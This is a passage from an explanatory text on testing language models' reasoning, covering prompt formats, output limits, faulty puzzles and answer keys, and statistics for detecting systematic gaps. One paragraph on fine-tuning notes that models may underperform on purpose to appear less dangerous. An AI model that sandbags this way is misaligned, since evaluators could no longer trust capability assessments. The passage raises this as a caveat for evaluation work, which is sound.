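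A handful of examples is too little to teach anyone English grammar, so the models must already have had most of the grammatical ability they needed. The original result accurately showed what models did without context, but it was a poor comparison with people. A fair comparison gives models and people similar help, including practice, feedback and room for rough work.

### Extra task demands

If a model's accuracy changes when only the way of answering changes, one way of answering makes an extra demand on the model. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for such demands in 13 openly available models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. In one experiment they showed a model two sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs",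 and asked which was more grammatical. They also checked, without asking the question, which sentence the model rated as more probable. Answering the question requires understanding the request as well as a sense of grammar, whereas comparing probabilities uses only the prediction that the model makes anyway.

Comparing probabilities generally gave higher accuracy than asking the models directly. When Hu and Frank asked directly, the models in two of the five families, Pythia and OLMo, scored little better than chance, so a critic who used only that method would have concluded that they could not recognise a grammatical sentence. The gap between the methods tended to be smaller in larger models. Hu and Frank found the same pattern when models predicted the last word of a passage, and in number puzzles, where they compared writing the answer with choosing it from a list, but the effect of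 size on the gap was not significant in a set of trick questions. In one model that they followed through training, the easier methods revealed abilities earlier.

The number puzzles provide weaker evidence than the grammar test. Guessing can help a model choose the right answer from a list but rarely helps it write the answer itself, so the gap could shrink with size partly because larger models guess less often. This explanation does not apply to the grammar test, where guessing scores 50% under both methods.

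Choosing from a list can also add a demand unrelated to the ability being tested. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) asked GPT-4 which of two stories was the better analogy to a third. GPT-4 was right on all 18 problems when the correct story came first but on only 13 when that story came second, while people scored 78% in either order. Hu and Frank avoided this problem by asking their grammar question in both orders.

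Companies often do not give testers the access needed to read a model's probabilities, so Hu and Frank had to leave out closed models. Testers can still change the answer format for those models. *ReasoningWeekly* (2025) did so with puzzles about words and general knowledge. On 69 puzzles that another model solved but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 never did, R1 picked the right answer out of two 95.65% of the time. Whether this shows a hidden ability depends on what R1 is claimed to lack. The result suggests that R1 did have the relevant knowledge, and that having to write the answer was an extra demand. It does not show that R1 could solve the puzzles, because solving them requires finding the answer rather than recognising it.

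### Too little computation at answer time

A language model does a fixed amount of processing for each piece of text it produces, so if it has to answer at once, it may not have enough steps for a problem that needs many. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal showing that Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, cannot solve many sequential problems in a single pass. A chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, gives it more steps. Developers train reasoning models to use a long chain of thought, and testers can often set its maximum length.

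Too little computation is the likely cause of a failure if accuracy on the same problems rises when the model is given more computation. Millière and Rathkopf give an example from Huginn, an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it produces a word. Huginn had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks into jars and has to buy larger jars "because the ___ were too big". With the wording and the model unchanged, Huginn favoured "jars" after a few rounds of processing and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds.

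A tester should therefore raise the budget until accuracy stops improving. If accuracy is still rising at the largest budget the tester can afford, the failure shows only what the model does with that budget.

### Missing tools and the dispute over letter strings

Puzzles like the one with *gh* led to a long argument over whether a missing tool had hidden an ability. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave letter-string puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates, and GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types. Critics suspected that it was drawing on similar material in its training data, so they used counterfactual tasks, which change a rule in a familiar task so that recalled answers no longer work but the same reasoning does. They changed the order of the alphabet and printed the new order in the prompt. Hodel and West's *Response*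 (2023) reported that GPT-3 did much worse with a shuffled alphabet and larger steps between letters, while people did about as well as before.

Lewis and Mitchell ran a more systematic version, testing three GPT models and 263 people on 28 shuffled alphabets, several made of symbols such as punctuation marks. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. As the alphabets became stranger, people's accuracy stayed roughly level while the models' accuracy fell, most steeply with symbols. The gap was smaller on the hardest puzzles, where people solved only 26% and GPT-4 about 20%.

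Lewis and Mitchell had checked whether GPT-4 understood the changed alphabets. It was always right when asked for the next letter, and right at least 97% of the time when asked for the previous one. They also tried three prompts and used the best. One of the rejected prompts closely followed the instructions for the human participants, including the worked example, but all three models did better with a plainer one. So copying the human procedure does not guarantee that a model can follow it as easily as people can.

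#### Was counting the obstacle?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, answered that the shuffled alphabet had introduced an auxiliary factor. To find the letter two places after *f* in an alphabet that begins *x y l k w b f z t*, a solver has to find *f* and count forward, and GPT-4 counted badly. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, which it used to look up the positions of letters. Plain GPT-4 had solved 21.7% of the puzzles, and the version with code did about as well as people. When the instructions forbade code, that version solved only 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code rather than another difference between the versions. A chain of thought without code helped plain GPT-4 somewhat, but less.

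The strongest evidence comes from an earlier version of the paper, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), which includes ten puzzles that required extending a sequence by a step of two. On nine of them, GPT-4 did not use code to measure the step, assumed it was one, and got the puzzle wrong. On the tenth, it used code and got the puzzle right. Performance varied with the suspected factor from puzzle to puzzle, which is much better evidence than a higher average score.

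Lewis and Mitchell denied that the puzzles require counting. They argued that a solver doesn't need to know that *b* is the sixth letter, only to understand what "next" and "previous" mean in a new alphabet, and that the alphabet was changed to test this understanding. In effect, they rejected the claim that the obstacle was independent of the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf side more with Webb and colleagues. They point out that people also have to keep track of how many steps to take but can look back at the printed alphabet, so the same demand may be much harder for a model to meet.

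The retest refutes the claim that GPT-4 could not solve such puzzles under any configuration. But it does not establish that counting was the obstacle, because the code both counted and turned a strange alphabet into ordinary numbers. If GPT-4's trouble was with unfamiliar sequences, the code would have removed that too. Webb and colleagues acknowledge the conversion and reply that people also solve problems by recasting them in a familiar form. This is a fair defence of the method as a way of solving puzzles, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4 failed without the code. A cleaner retest would print beside each letter the two letters that follow it in the strange alphabet, which would remove the need to count but leave the alphabet just as unfamiliar.

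Counting also doesn't explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They used grids of digits with one cell missing, normally the last. When they moved the gap to a random cell, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. When asked where the gap was, GPT-4 answered correctly in nine trials out of nine. However, the prompt for the grid task asked for only the answer, as briefly as possible, so too little computation could still explain the drop.

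#### Children and newer models

Stevenson and colleagues compared 62 adults and 42 children aged seven to nine with four models from 2024, on easy letter strings in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols. To match conditions, they gave the models a worked example and nearly the same instructions as the children received, and let the models see their own earlier answers.

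| Share of puzzles solved | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

In a separate check, Claude 3.5 could name the next and previous items about equally well in all three alphabets, so a lack of that basic skill does not explain its drop. But while the conditions were matched for instructions, they were not matched for time to think, because the models could write at most ten tokens (word fragments) per answer, which left no room to work through the problem.

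*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) reports a similar decline in Llama 3.1 70B as more letters were moved out of place. All these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. None used a model trained to reason at length, and Lewis and Mitchell explicitly left testing such models for later work. The experiments document a real weakness of those earlier models when they had to answer briefly and without tools, but they are not evidence about a reasoning model of late 2026.

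### Interference inside the model

A network can contain a sound general method and still give wrong answers because another mechanism overrides it. Millière and Rathkopf's main example is small Transformers that learn modular addition, as when 9 o'clock plus five hours makes 2 o'clock. Nanda and colleagues found that such a network can form a circuit that works for any sum while answers it memorised earlier still lower its scores on new sums. The scores improve only later in training, when the network loses the memorised answers.

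The typical outward sign of interference is a wrong answer that would be right for a more familiar question. In one of Hu and Frank's trick questions, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the intuitive answer is $3, and the larger models in their study strongly preferred such answers. A tester can rewrite the problem so that the intuitive answer no longer fits. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also intervene directly. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) found that replacing a model's internal representations at critical points in the text partly restored the flow of information in some analogies that the model had failed.

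Interference from familiar answers is a weak defence against the claim that a system lacks general reasoning. Unfamiliar problems often resemble familiar ones, and general reasoning requires being able to set the familiar answer aside. Interference is a better defence against a narrower claim, such as that a network has no general method for addition.

### A ladder of elicitation

A tester can apply the remedies in order of increasing effort. Each remedy rules out some explanations of a failure, provided that the tester keeps the earlier ones in place.

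| Rung | What it can remove | What a failure there supports |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Nothing | The model fails when someone asks in this way |
| Examples | Confusion about the task or the answer format | The model fails although it has seen what a right answer looks like |
| Longer reasoning | Too little computation | The model fails within this budget |
| Tools | Trouble with counting, arithmetic or memory | The difficulty lies outside the work that the tools took over |
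| Repeated attempts | Bad luck | The success rate is below about $3/n$ after $n$ independent failures |
| Fine-tuning | Habits that hold back an ability the model already has | A modest amount of training does not bring the ability out |

A failure is more informative when testers check which part of the answer is wrong. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two small open models on letter-string puzzles in the normal alphabet. With two examples in the prompt, both models solved most puzzles that move the last letter one step forward, but puzzles that move the first letter one step back remained harder. On these, one of the models, Gemma, got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time but always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. Gemma could evidently follow the format, so its trouble was with stepping backwards.

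A model's success with tools does not refute the claim that it lacks the ability without them. Success after fine-tuning is good evidence that the model already had the ability only if the fine-tuning took very little training.

A failure after fine-tuning is not conclusive either. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that models may do better with strategies unlike a person's, so training a model to imitate human demonstrations can limit its performance. Models may also underperform on purpose, for instance to appear less dangerous. Where that is a realistic possibility, it weakens every conclusion that a model lacks an ability. Fine-tuning removes this problem only if the model also underperforms during training and the training penalises it for doing so.

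### Does "a better prompt" make absence unfalsifiable?

Critics reasonably object that whenever a model fails, a defender can reply that a better prompt would have worked. Nobody can try every prompt, so the claim that the model has the ability becomes unfalsifiable.

The complaint is fair when the reply is vague, but a defender who names the obstacle is predicting that performance should recover once it is removed. "GPT-4 failed because it could not count" was a good reply because an experiment could have shown it was false. "A better prompt would have worked" can't be tested until someone says how the prompt would be better.

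Each failed prediction also lowers the probability of the ability. Suppose that a capable model always passes when nothing is in the way and an incapable one always fails. Three named factors each have a 25% chance of blocking a capable model, independently of one another, and there is a 10% chance that something nobody has thought of blocks it. For a tester who starts at 50%, the first failure lowers the probability of the ability to

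$$\frac{1-0.75^3\times0.9}{1+(1-0.75^3\times0.9)}\approx0.38$$

If the tester removes the factors one after another, without restoring any, and the model continues to fail, the probability that it is capable falls to 33%, then 25%, then 9%. The last removal lowers the probability most, because no known factor could then explain a capable model's failure. If the tester restores each factor before removing the next, the probability falls only to 19%, because a capable model held back by two factors at once would still fail every time. The remaining 9% comes entirely from the unknown factor, and is the weight that the objection "a better prompt might work" deserves in this example.

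Before each retest, the tester names a factor suspected of causing the failure and predicts how much performance will recover without it. The tester then removes the factor, without doing any of the reasoning for the model, and runs the test again. If performance recovers as predicted, the failure was not evidence of a missing ability. If it doesn't, the tester keeps that factor out and tests the next one. Testing can stop when nobody can name another factor and give some reason to suspect it. After that, anyone who still thinks a better prompt would let the model succeed should supply one.

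Suppose a model solves 95% of ordinary seating puzzles but only 40% of those with one unfamiliar rule. A defender of the model suspects that it misreads the rule, so the tester shows it finished seating plans and asks whether each one obeys the rule. The model answers 98% correctly, which makes misreading unlikely. The defender then suspects too little computation, but ten times the computing budget raises accuracy only to 43%. To test whether memory is the problem, the tester adds a program that displays who currently sits where. If accuracy rises to 90%, the model could already handle the rule but was losing track of the seats. Adding a search program would also raise accuracy, but this would not support the defender's case, because the program would be doing the reasoning.

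## Checking the problems, the scoring and the output limits

Sometimes a model fails because the test is faulty. The puzzle may have no solution, the answer key may be wrong, or the correct answer may not fit within the limit on the model's output. Two of these faults came up in the argument over *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper published in June 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. It reported that models trained to reason at length broke down completely on simple puzzles once the puzzles were large enough.

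### Four puzzles and a collapse

Shojaee and colleagues wanted puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules, and that a simulator could check move by move. They chose four:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. Only one disk moves at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, equal numbers of red and blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space.
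- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The main models were DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens. The results cover 25 answers per model at each size, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained even one wrong move.

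Reasoning models beat their ordinary counterparts on medium-sized puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to about zero beyond some size, which was around eight disks for Tower of Hanoi. As the models approached that point, their chains of thought became shorter, although most of their token budget was unused. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, took their paper as proof that even the latest reasoning models fail to reason reliably beyond what their training covered.

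In a further experiment, the prompts for two of the puzzles included a solution algorithm, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy hardly changed. This is informative for Tower of Hanoi, because the algorithm determines every move. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence, because the pseudocode in that prompt tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that followed it still had to search for the solution.

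### Long answers and impossible crossings

Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the collapse on the design of the test. (Claude Opus, an AI model, wrote most of the text.) One objection was that the longer solutions exceeded the output limit. A solution for $n$ disks needs at least $2^n-1$ moves, and each move takes about ten tokens to write. Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen about 82,000, so no model with a limit of 64,000 could have written out a solution for thirteen.

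But the collapse came at around eight disks, where the full list of 255 moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models choose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some short answers, but not wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. They also dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested up to eight disks with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer hit the limit, so it was not the main problem at that size.

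Lawsen was right that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, and the Apple team had tested six and more. A model that correctly replied that the puzzle was impossible would have scored zero. The revised paper leaves these cases out. Shojaee and colleagues argue that their finding stands because most of the models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

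Blocks World had a smaller mismatch between the prompt and the scoring. Lawsen quotes a prompt that asked for the shortest solution, but the simulator accepted any valid solution, which is much easier to find. The prompt in the revised paper no longer asks for the shortest solution.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in a few trials. This shows that the models could state the method. It is weak evidence that they could work out the method themselves, because such programs are common in textbooks and online.

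### What the replications found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version ten times. When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, the model solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work.

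The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat for four lets two pairs cross and one pair bring the boat back, again and again, without breaking the rule. But the model still had to write nearly 200 correct crossings in a row, so long answers alone did not make it fail.

For the Tower of Hanoi, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked the model for only a few moves at a time, starting from the position reached so far, so the output limit was no longer a problem. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

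So the Tower of Hanoi finding held for mid-2025 models working without tools, but the River Crossing finding held only for the models the Apple team tested, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs. That matters because the early River Crossing failures were the original paper's best evidence of a problem other than length. The puzzle takes only 11 moves, too few for the length of the answer to explain a failure.

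*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer and older models on nine puzzles, including all of Apple's except Blocks World. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of all tests and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Both did well on River Crossing, and GPT-5 Pro got furthest on Checker Jumping. On Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed the fourth level of difficulty. The difficulty at which performance collapsed varied by model and puzzle, which suggests limited reliability more than a complete lack of reasoning.

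This test also has faults. Utsho and colleagues count an answer as a "collapse" if it hits the output limit or if their program cannot read it, so the count doesn't separate a lack of ability from a lack of space or a formatting problem. Nearly every model also failed the easiest level of Sudoku, which was supposed to check only that the model understood the rules and the format, so the first thing to suspect is the prompt or the checking program. All six models are also older than the best ones of late 2026.

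### How a steady error rate can look like a collapse

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of a perfect answer with $n$ disks is

$$P(\text{perfect})=p^{\,2^n-1}$$

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so this chance falls very quickly.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
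|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.001% | 1.7% | 66% |

At 99.9% accuracy per move, the model solves most eight-disk puzzles and almost no twelve-disk ones, though it reasons the same way in both. A sudden drop is therefore poor evidence that a model was only matching patterns. Utsho and colleagues expected genuine reasoning to decline gradually and pattern matching to fail abruptly, but they gave a version of this formula and noted that it produces a sharp collapse.

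The formula shows that a steady error rate could produce a collapse, but it does not fit Apple's results well. If the first wrong move typically comes around move 50, the error rate is about 2% per move. A model with that rate would fail nearly half of all five-disk puzzles, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost all of them.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant, independent error rate fits poorly. They propose that small errors build up in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, and that the output goes wrong once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy $a$ on a task of length $c$ has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate $r$ and the number $q$ of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When $q=2$ it simplifies to

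$$a=1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

If a model following this curve gets half of its 100-move answers right, it gets 99.9% of its 31-move answers right but only 10% of its 255-move answers. With a constant error rate, it would get 81% and 17% right. The new curve stays near 100% for longer and then drops faster, which is closer to what the Apple team saw.

To test the idea on Tower of Hanoi, Raju and Netrapalli gave three models from 2025 a simple rule that names the disk to move at each step. They shuffled the disks' labels so that memorised solutions would not help, and asked for the first $c$ moves with ten disks. Accuracy collapsed along their curve as $c$ grew. They conclude that accumulated random error caused the collapse, not a failure of reasoning. The curve also fitted most of their other tasks, such as reversing lists and multiplying. But it did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary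 addition at all until the prompt forced the model to use one fixed method.

The replication with Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't fit this explanation easily. If errors build up over a long text, asking for a few moves at a time should have helped, but it made little difference. However, that prompt did not give a rule for choosing moves, so the model may have been choosing bad moves instead of losing track of the disks. *LEAD* (2026) uses a format that can separate these two causes. Its prompt explains the best strategy, and the model writes down each move and the resulting position, so a tester can see whether the model chose the wrong move or updated the position wrongly.

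### Whether reliable execution is part of reasoning

Like Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, Raju and Netrapalli observed that models fail on long puzzles even when given the method, but the two groups disagree about whether this is a failure of reasoning. The Apple team considers carrying out logical steps correctly to be part of reasoning. They compare the test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the students understand. They also ask how a model that cannot follow a sequence of steps could write complex code.

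This is a reasonable position. One wrong step can ruin a proof, and good reasoners check their work. A model with 99% accuracy per move has almost no chance of solving the ten-disk puzzle, but if it caught and fixed nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective accuracy would rise to 99.9% and its chance of success to 36%. In the harder puzzles, the models Apple tested often settled on an early wrong answer and used up the rest of their thinking on it. That is a weakness in reasoning, even if the original mistake was only noise.

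But an execution failure shows only that the model reasons unreliably over long sequences, which is a narrower claim than many critics made. The model may still be able to reason and have methods that work across domains. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves if they had to write them all out without moving real disks. And a model that can write and run a program doesn't need to do the moves itself, so any claim about what a whole system can do has to take this into account.

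### What all-or-nothing scoring hides

The same arithmetic affects reports of progress. On the ten-disk puzzle, a model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per move goes from almost no perfect answers to 36%, and improving again to 99.99% takes it to 90%. A chart of perfect answers would make the ability seem to appear suddenly, although the error rate fell tenfold each time.

Researchers had reported that some abilities appeared suddenly as models grew. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many of these jumps depended on the scoring. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, instead of marking it right or wrong, the improvement was much smoother.

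Partial credit can mislead too. In Tower of Hanoi there are never more than three legal moves, so a program that picks legal moves at random will choose the best one at least a third of the time. A partial score needs a baseline like this. All-or-nothing scoring is also the right choice when a single mistake makes the result useless. It helps to report the position of the first wrong move alongside accuracy, as the Apple team did, because it shows how far the model got.

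### When the answer key is wrong

A simulator can check a list of moves without an answer key, but most tests compare the model's answer with one that a person worked out. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a leading expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, using tools, got 49 right. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found that two questions did not fully specify their conventions, so a correct answer that used a different convention from the key could have been marked wrong. They changed the key to accept the alternatives that the models had used, and warned that other ambiguities might remain.

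Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose that 4% of the answers in a key are wrong, and that a model's mistakes never happen to match them. The faulty key then accounts for about 4% of apparent failures if the model truly gets half the questions wrong, but about 66% if it truly gets only 2% wrong. A strong model's few remaining failures may therefore be mostly errors by the people who wrote the test. In physics, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert re-grading exposed broken evaluations and left models close to the top score on leading benchmarks.

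Expert mathematicians make such errors too. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems in June 2026, correcting 135 and removing 12.

A separate collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, uses questions that nobody has solved. Epoch AI writes a program for each one to check proposed solutions. The program can confirm that a mathematical object has the required properties, but it cannot confirm that no such object exists, so every answer fails if there is none. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* roughly estimates that at least 10% of the problems, and probably less than 40%, are unsolvable in this way. Even a perfect solver might therefore score only 60% to 90%. Expert mathematicians have also failed to solve these problems, so a model's failure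 on one is almost no evidence against it, though a success is impressive.

### Five checks, in order

A tester who wants to use a failure as evidence can check the test in this order, because once a check finds a fault in an item, that item needs no further checks.

1. Check that each problem has a solution. For a seating puzzle, a program can try every order, which also shows whether more than one plan obeys the rules. If the test includes impossible puzzles on purpose, the scoring should give credit for recognising them.

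2. Check the answer key by having a second person or program solve the problems independently. If several strong models agree on an answer that the key rejects, an expert should work through the problem again. The expert should also recheck some answers that the key accepted, since rechecking only the failures can only raise the score.

3. Check that the model has room to answer. The tester can write out a correct answer, count its tokens and add a generous allowance for reasoning. A Tower of Hanoi answer with 12 disks takes up nearly two thirds of a 64,000-token limit before the model has done any thinking.

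4. Check the scoring rule by running it on answers whose status is already known. These should include correct answers in several formats, and answers with a single deliberate mistake. If one slip fails a long answer, the tester should also report where the first slip occurred.

5. Read a random sample of the failures. If a fifth of them are the test's fault, reading 14 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one. The reader should separate wrong steps from refusals, unfinished answers and correct answers that the scorer misread, and count only the wrong steps as possible evidence of a missing ability.

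## Designing tests that can show a systematic gap

Suppose two models each solve 80% of a large set of seating puzzles. The first fails about a fifth of the puzzles of every kind. The second solves 98% of the ordinary puzzles but only 62% of the other half, which contain an unfamiliar rule. Only the second model has a systematic gap, meaning that its failures recur when a stated feature is present and can be predicted from that feature in advance. Someone who denies that a model has general reasoning has to show that it reasons only under some conditions. A systematic gap is evidence of this, whereas scattered errors show only that the model is unreliable.

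The critic has to name the feature expected to cause failure before seeing the results, because a long list of errors will contain some pattern by chance. If the claim is about general reasoning, the feature should also predict failure in more than one domain. A model that fails seating puzzles with unfamiliar rules may just be bad at seating puzzles, but if unfamiliar rules also make it fail at timetables, card games and tax calculations, they are the more likely cause. The gap must also remain after controlling for anything else that changed along with the feature, such as the length of the problem, the size of the numbers or the difficulty for people.

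### How much of a drop needs explaining

An altered problem may be harder for everyone, so a drop in accuracy means little until people have taken the same test. Suppose a model solves 92% of some familiar problems and 70% of the altered versions, while people go from 90% to 85%. The excess drop is

$$G=(92-70)-(90-85)=17\text{ points}$$

The 5 points that people lost are an estimate of how much harder the alteration made the problems. The other 17 points that the model lost need an explanation specific to the model. Percentage points can mislead when the two groups start from very different scores, so the relative change in error rate is a useful second measure. Here the model's error rate rose from 8% to 30%, nearly fourfold, while people's rose from 10% to 15%. The alteration hurt the model's performance much more by both measures.

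With each of the four percentages based on 100 independent answers, the 95% confidence interval for the excess runs from about 3 to 31 points. The gap is probably real, but it could be small.

Smaller drops are easily lost in the noise. If a model gets 92 of 100 original problems right and 85 of 100 altered ones, and the tester treats the two sets as independent, the standard error of the difference is

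$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92\times0.08+0.85\times0.15}{100}}\approx0.045$$

The drop of 7 points is then about 1.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 12% of the time.

Every altered problem has an original, so the tester can compare results within each pair. Only pairs that the model solves in one form and fails in the other count, because the rest provide no evidence about the effect of the alteration. Each row below is consistent with scores of 92 and 85.

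| Solved only in the original form | Solved only in the altered form | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 8 | 1 | 3.9% |
| 15 | 8 | 21% |

Pairing helps when mostly the same problems are hard for a model in both forms, as in the first two rows. In the third row, the model's answers changed in both directions, and the drop could easily be due to chance. Readers can make this comparison only if the tester publishes the result for every problem.

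### Altered versions of known problems

The simplest way to look for a gap is to take problems that a model may have seen in training and change them. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, started from GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables, and added conditions to keep the answers sensible. They then generated 50 versions of each problem and gave all 5,000 to 25 models. In a further test, they added a clause that looked relevant but made no difference to the answer. Some of their results:

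| Accuracy | 100 originals | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models of the time were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data.

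#### Were the drops real?

The evidence from changing the names and numbers in problems is weak. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 post by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov on the ICLR Blogposts site, tested each model's change in score separately. The change was not statistically significant for 21 of the 25 models. Three models did significantly worse on the altered problems and one did significantly better. Two of these four results, those for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, are doubtful because of what looks like a copying error. Their published scores on the altered problems are identical to those of their instruction-tuned versions, although the scores on the original problems differ by 17 and 13 points.

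Ivanova and colleagues did not have results for individual questions, so they treated the two sets of problems as independent, which made a drop harder to detect. When they pooled seven models from different families, they found some evidence of a general decline, though it was only just significant for one selection of models and not quite significant for another in a two-sided test.

Ivanova and colleagues also found that the drop in accuracy could instead come from larger numbers, which make arithmetic slips more likely. In the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues used as their illustration, the original problem had 62 toys, but the new versions had between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that this would lower Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on that template by 4.5 points even if the model set up every sum correctly. Its actual drop across all templates was 5.9 points.

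Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. They argued that someone who understands a problem should solve every version in which only the names differ, so the test should be whether a model that solves the original also solves these versions. Gemma2-9b often did not. This is a good argument for comparing results within pairs, and when only the names change, larger numbers cannot explain a failure. But it sets a standard of near-perfect consistency, and a model that falls short may still be able to reason, though unreliably.

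Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the openly available models. Their analysis gave each template its own level of difficulty, which has much the same effect as pairing. Eight models showed a significant change, before any correction for testing 20 models. The altered problems did contain larger numbers, and when the researchers allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight, though that alone does not prove that the numbers caused those four drops.

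Długosz and colleagues varied the prompt to find out why the models failed. The gap in Phi-2 disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the arithmetic. The gap in Gemma-2b disappeared when the prompt had the model list the given quantities first. In Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the gap appeared only with the original style of prompt, and they could explain it only by patterns learned in training. So the same alteration caused failures in several models for different reasons, and only some of those failures support the claim that models were repeating memorised steps. All 20 models are small by current standards, with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

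#### The irrelevant clause

Adding an irrelevant clause causes drops much too large to be noise, and Ivanova and colleagues found them significant in every model. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause did not generally help.

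A clause meant to be irrelevant might lower accuracy on an arithmetic problem because a reader could reasonably think it is there for a purpose. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems with irrelevant clauses, so the rerun used 945 new clauses written by an AI model. Across all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. A second AI model judged only 117 of them truly irrelevant. On those, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no drop.

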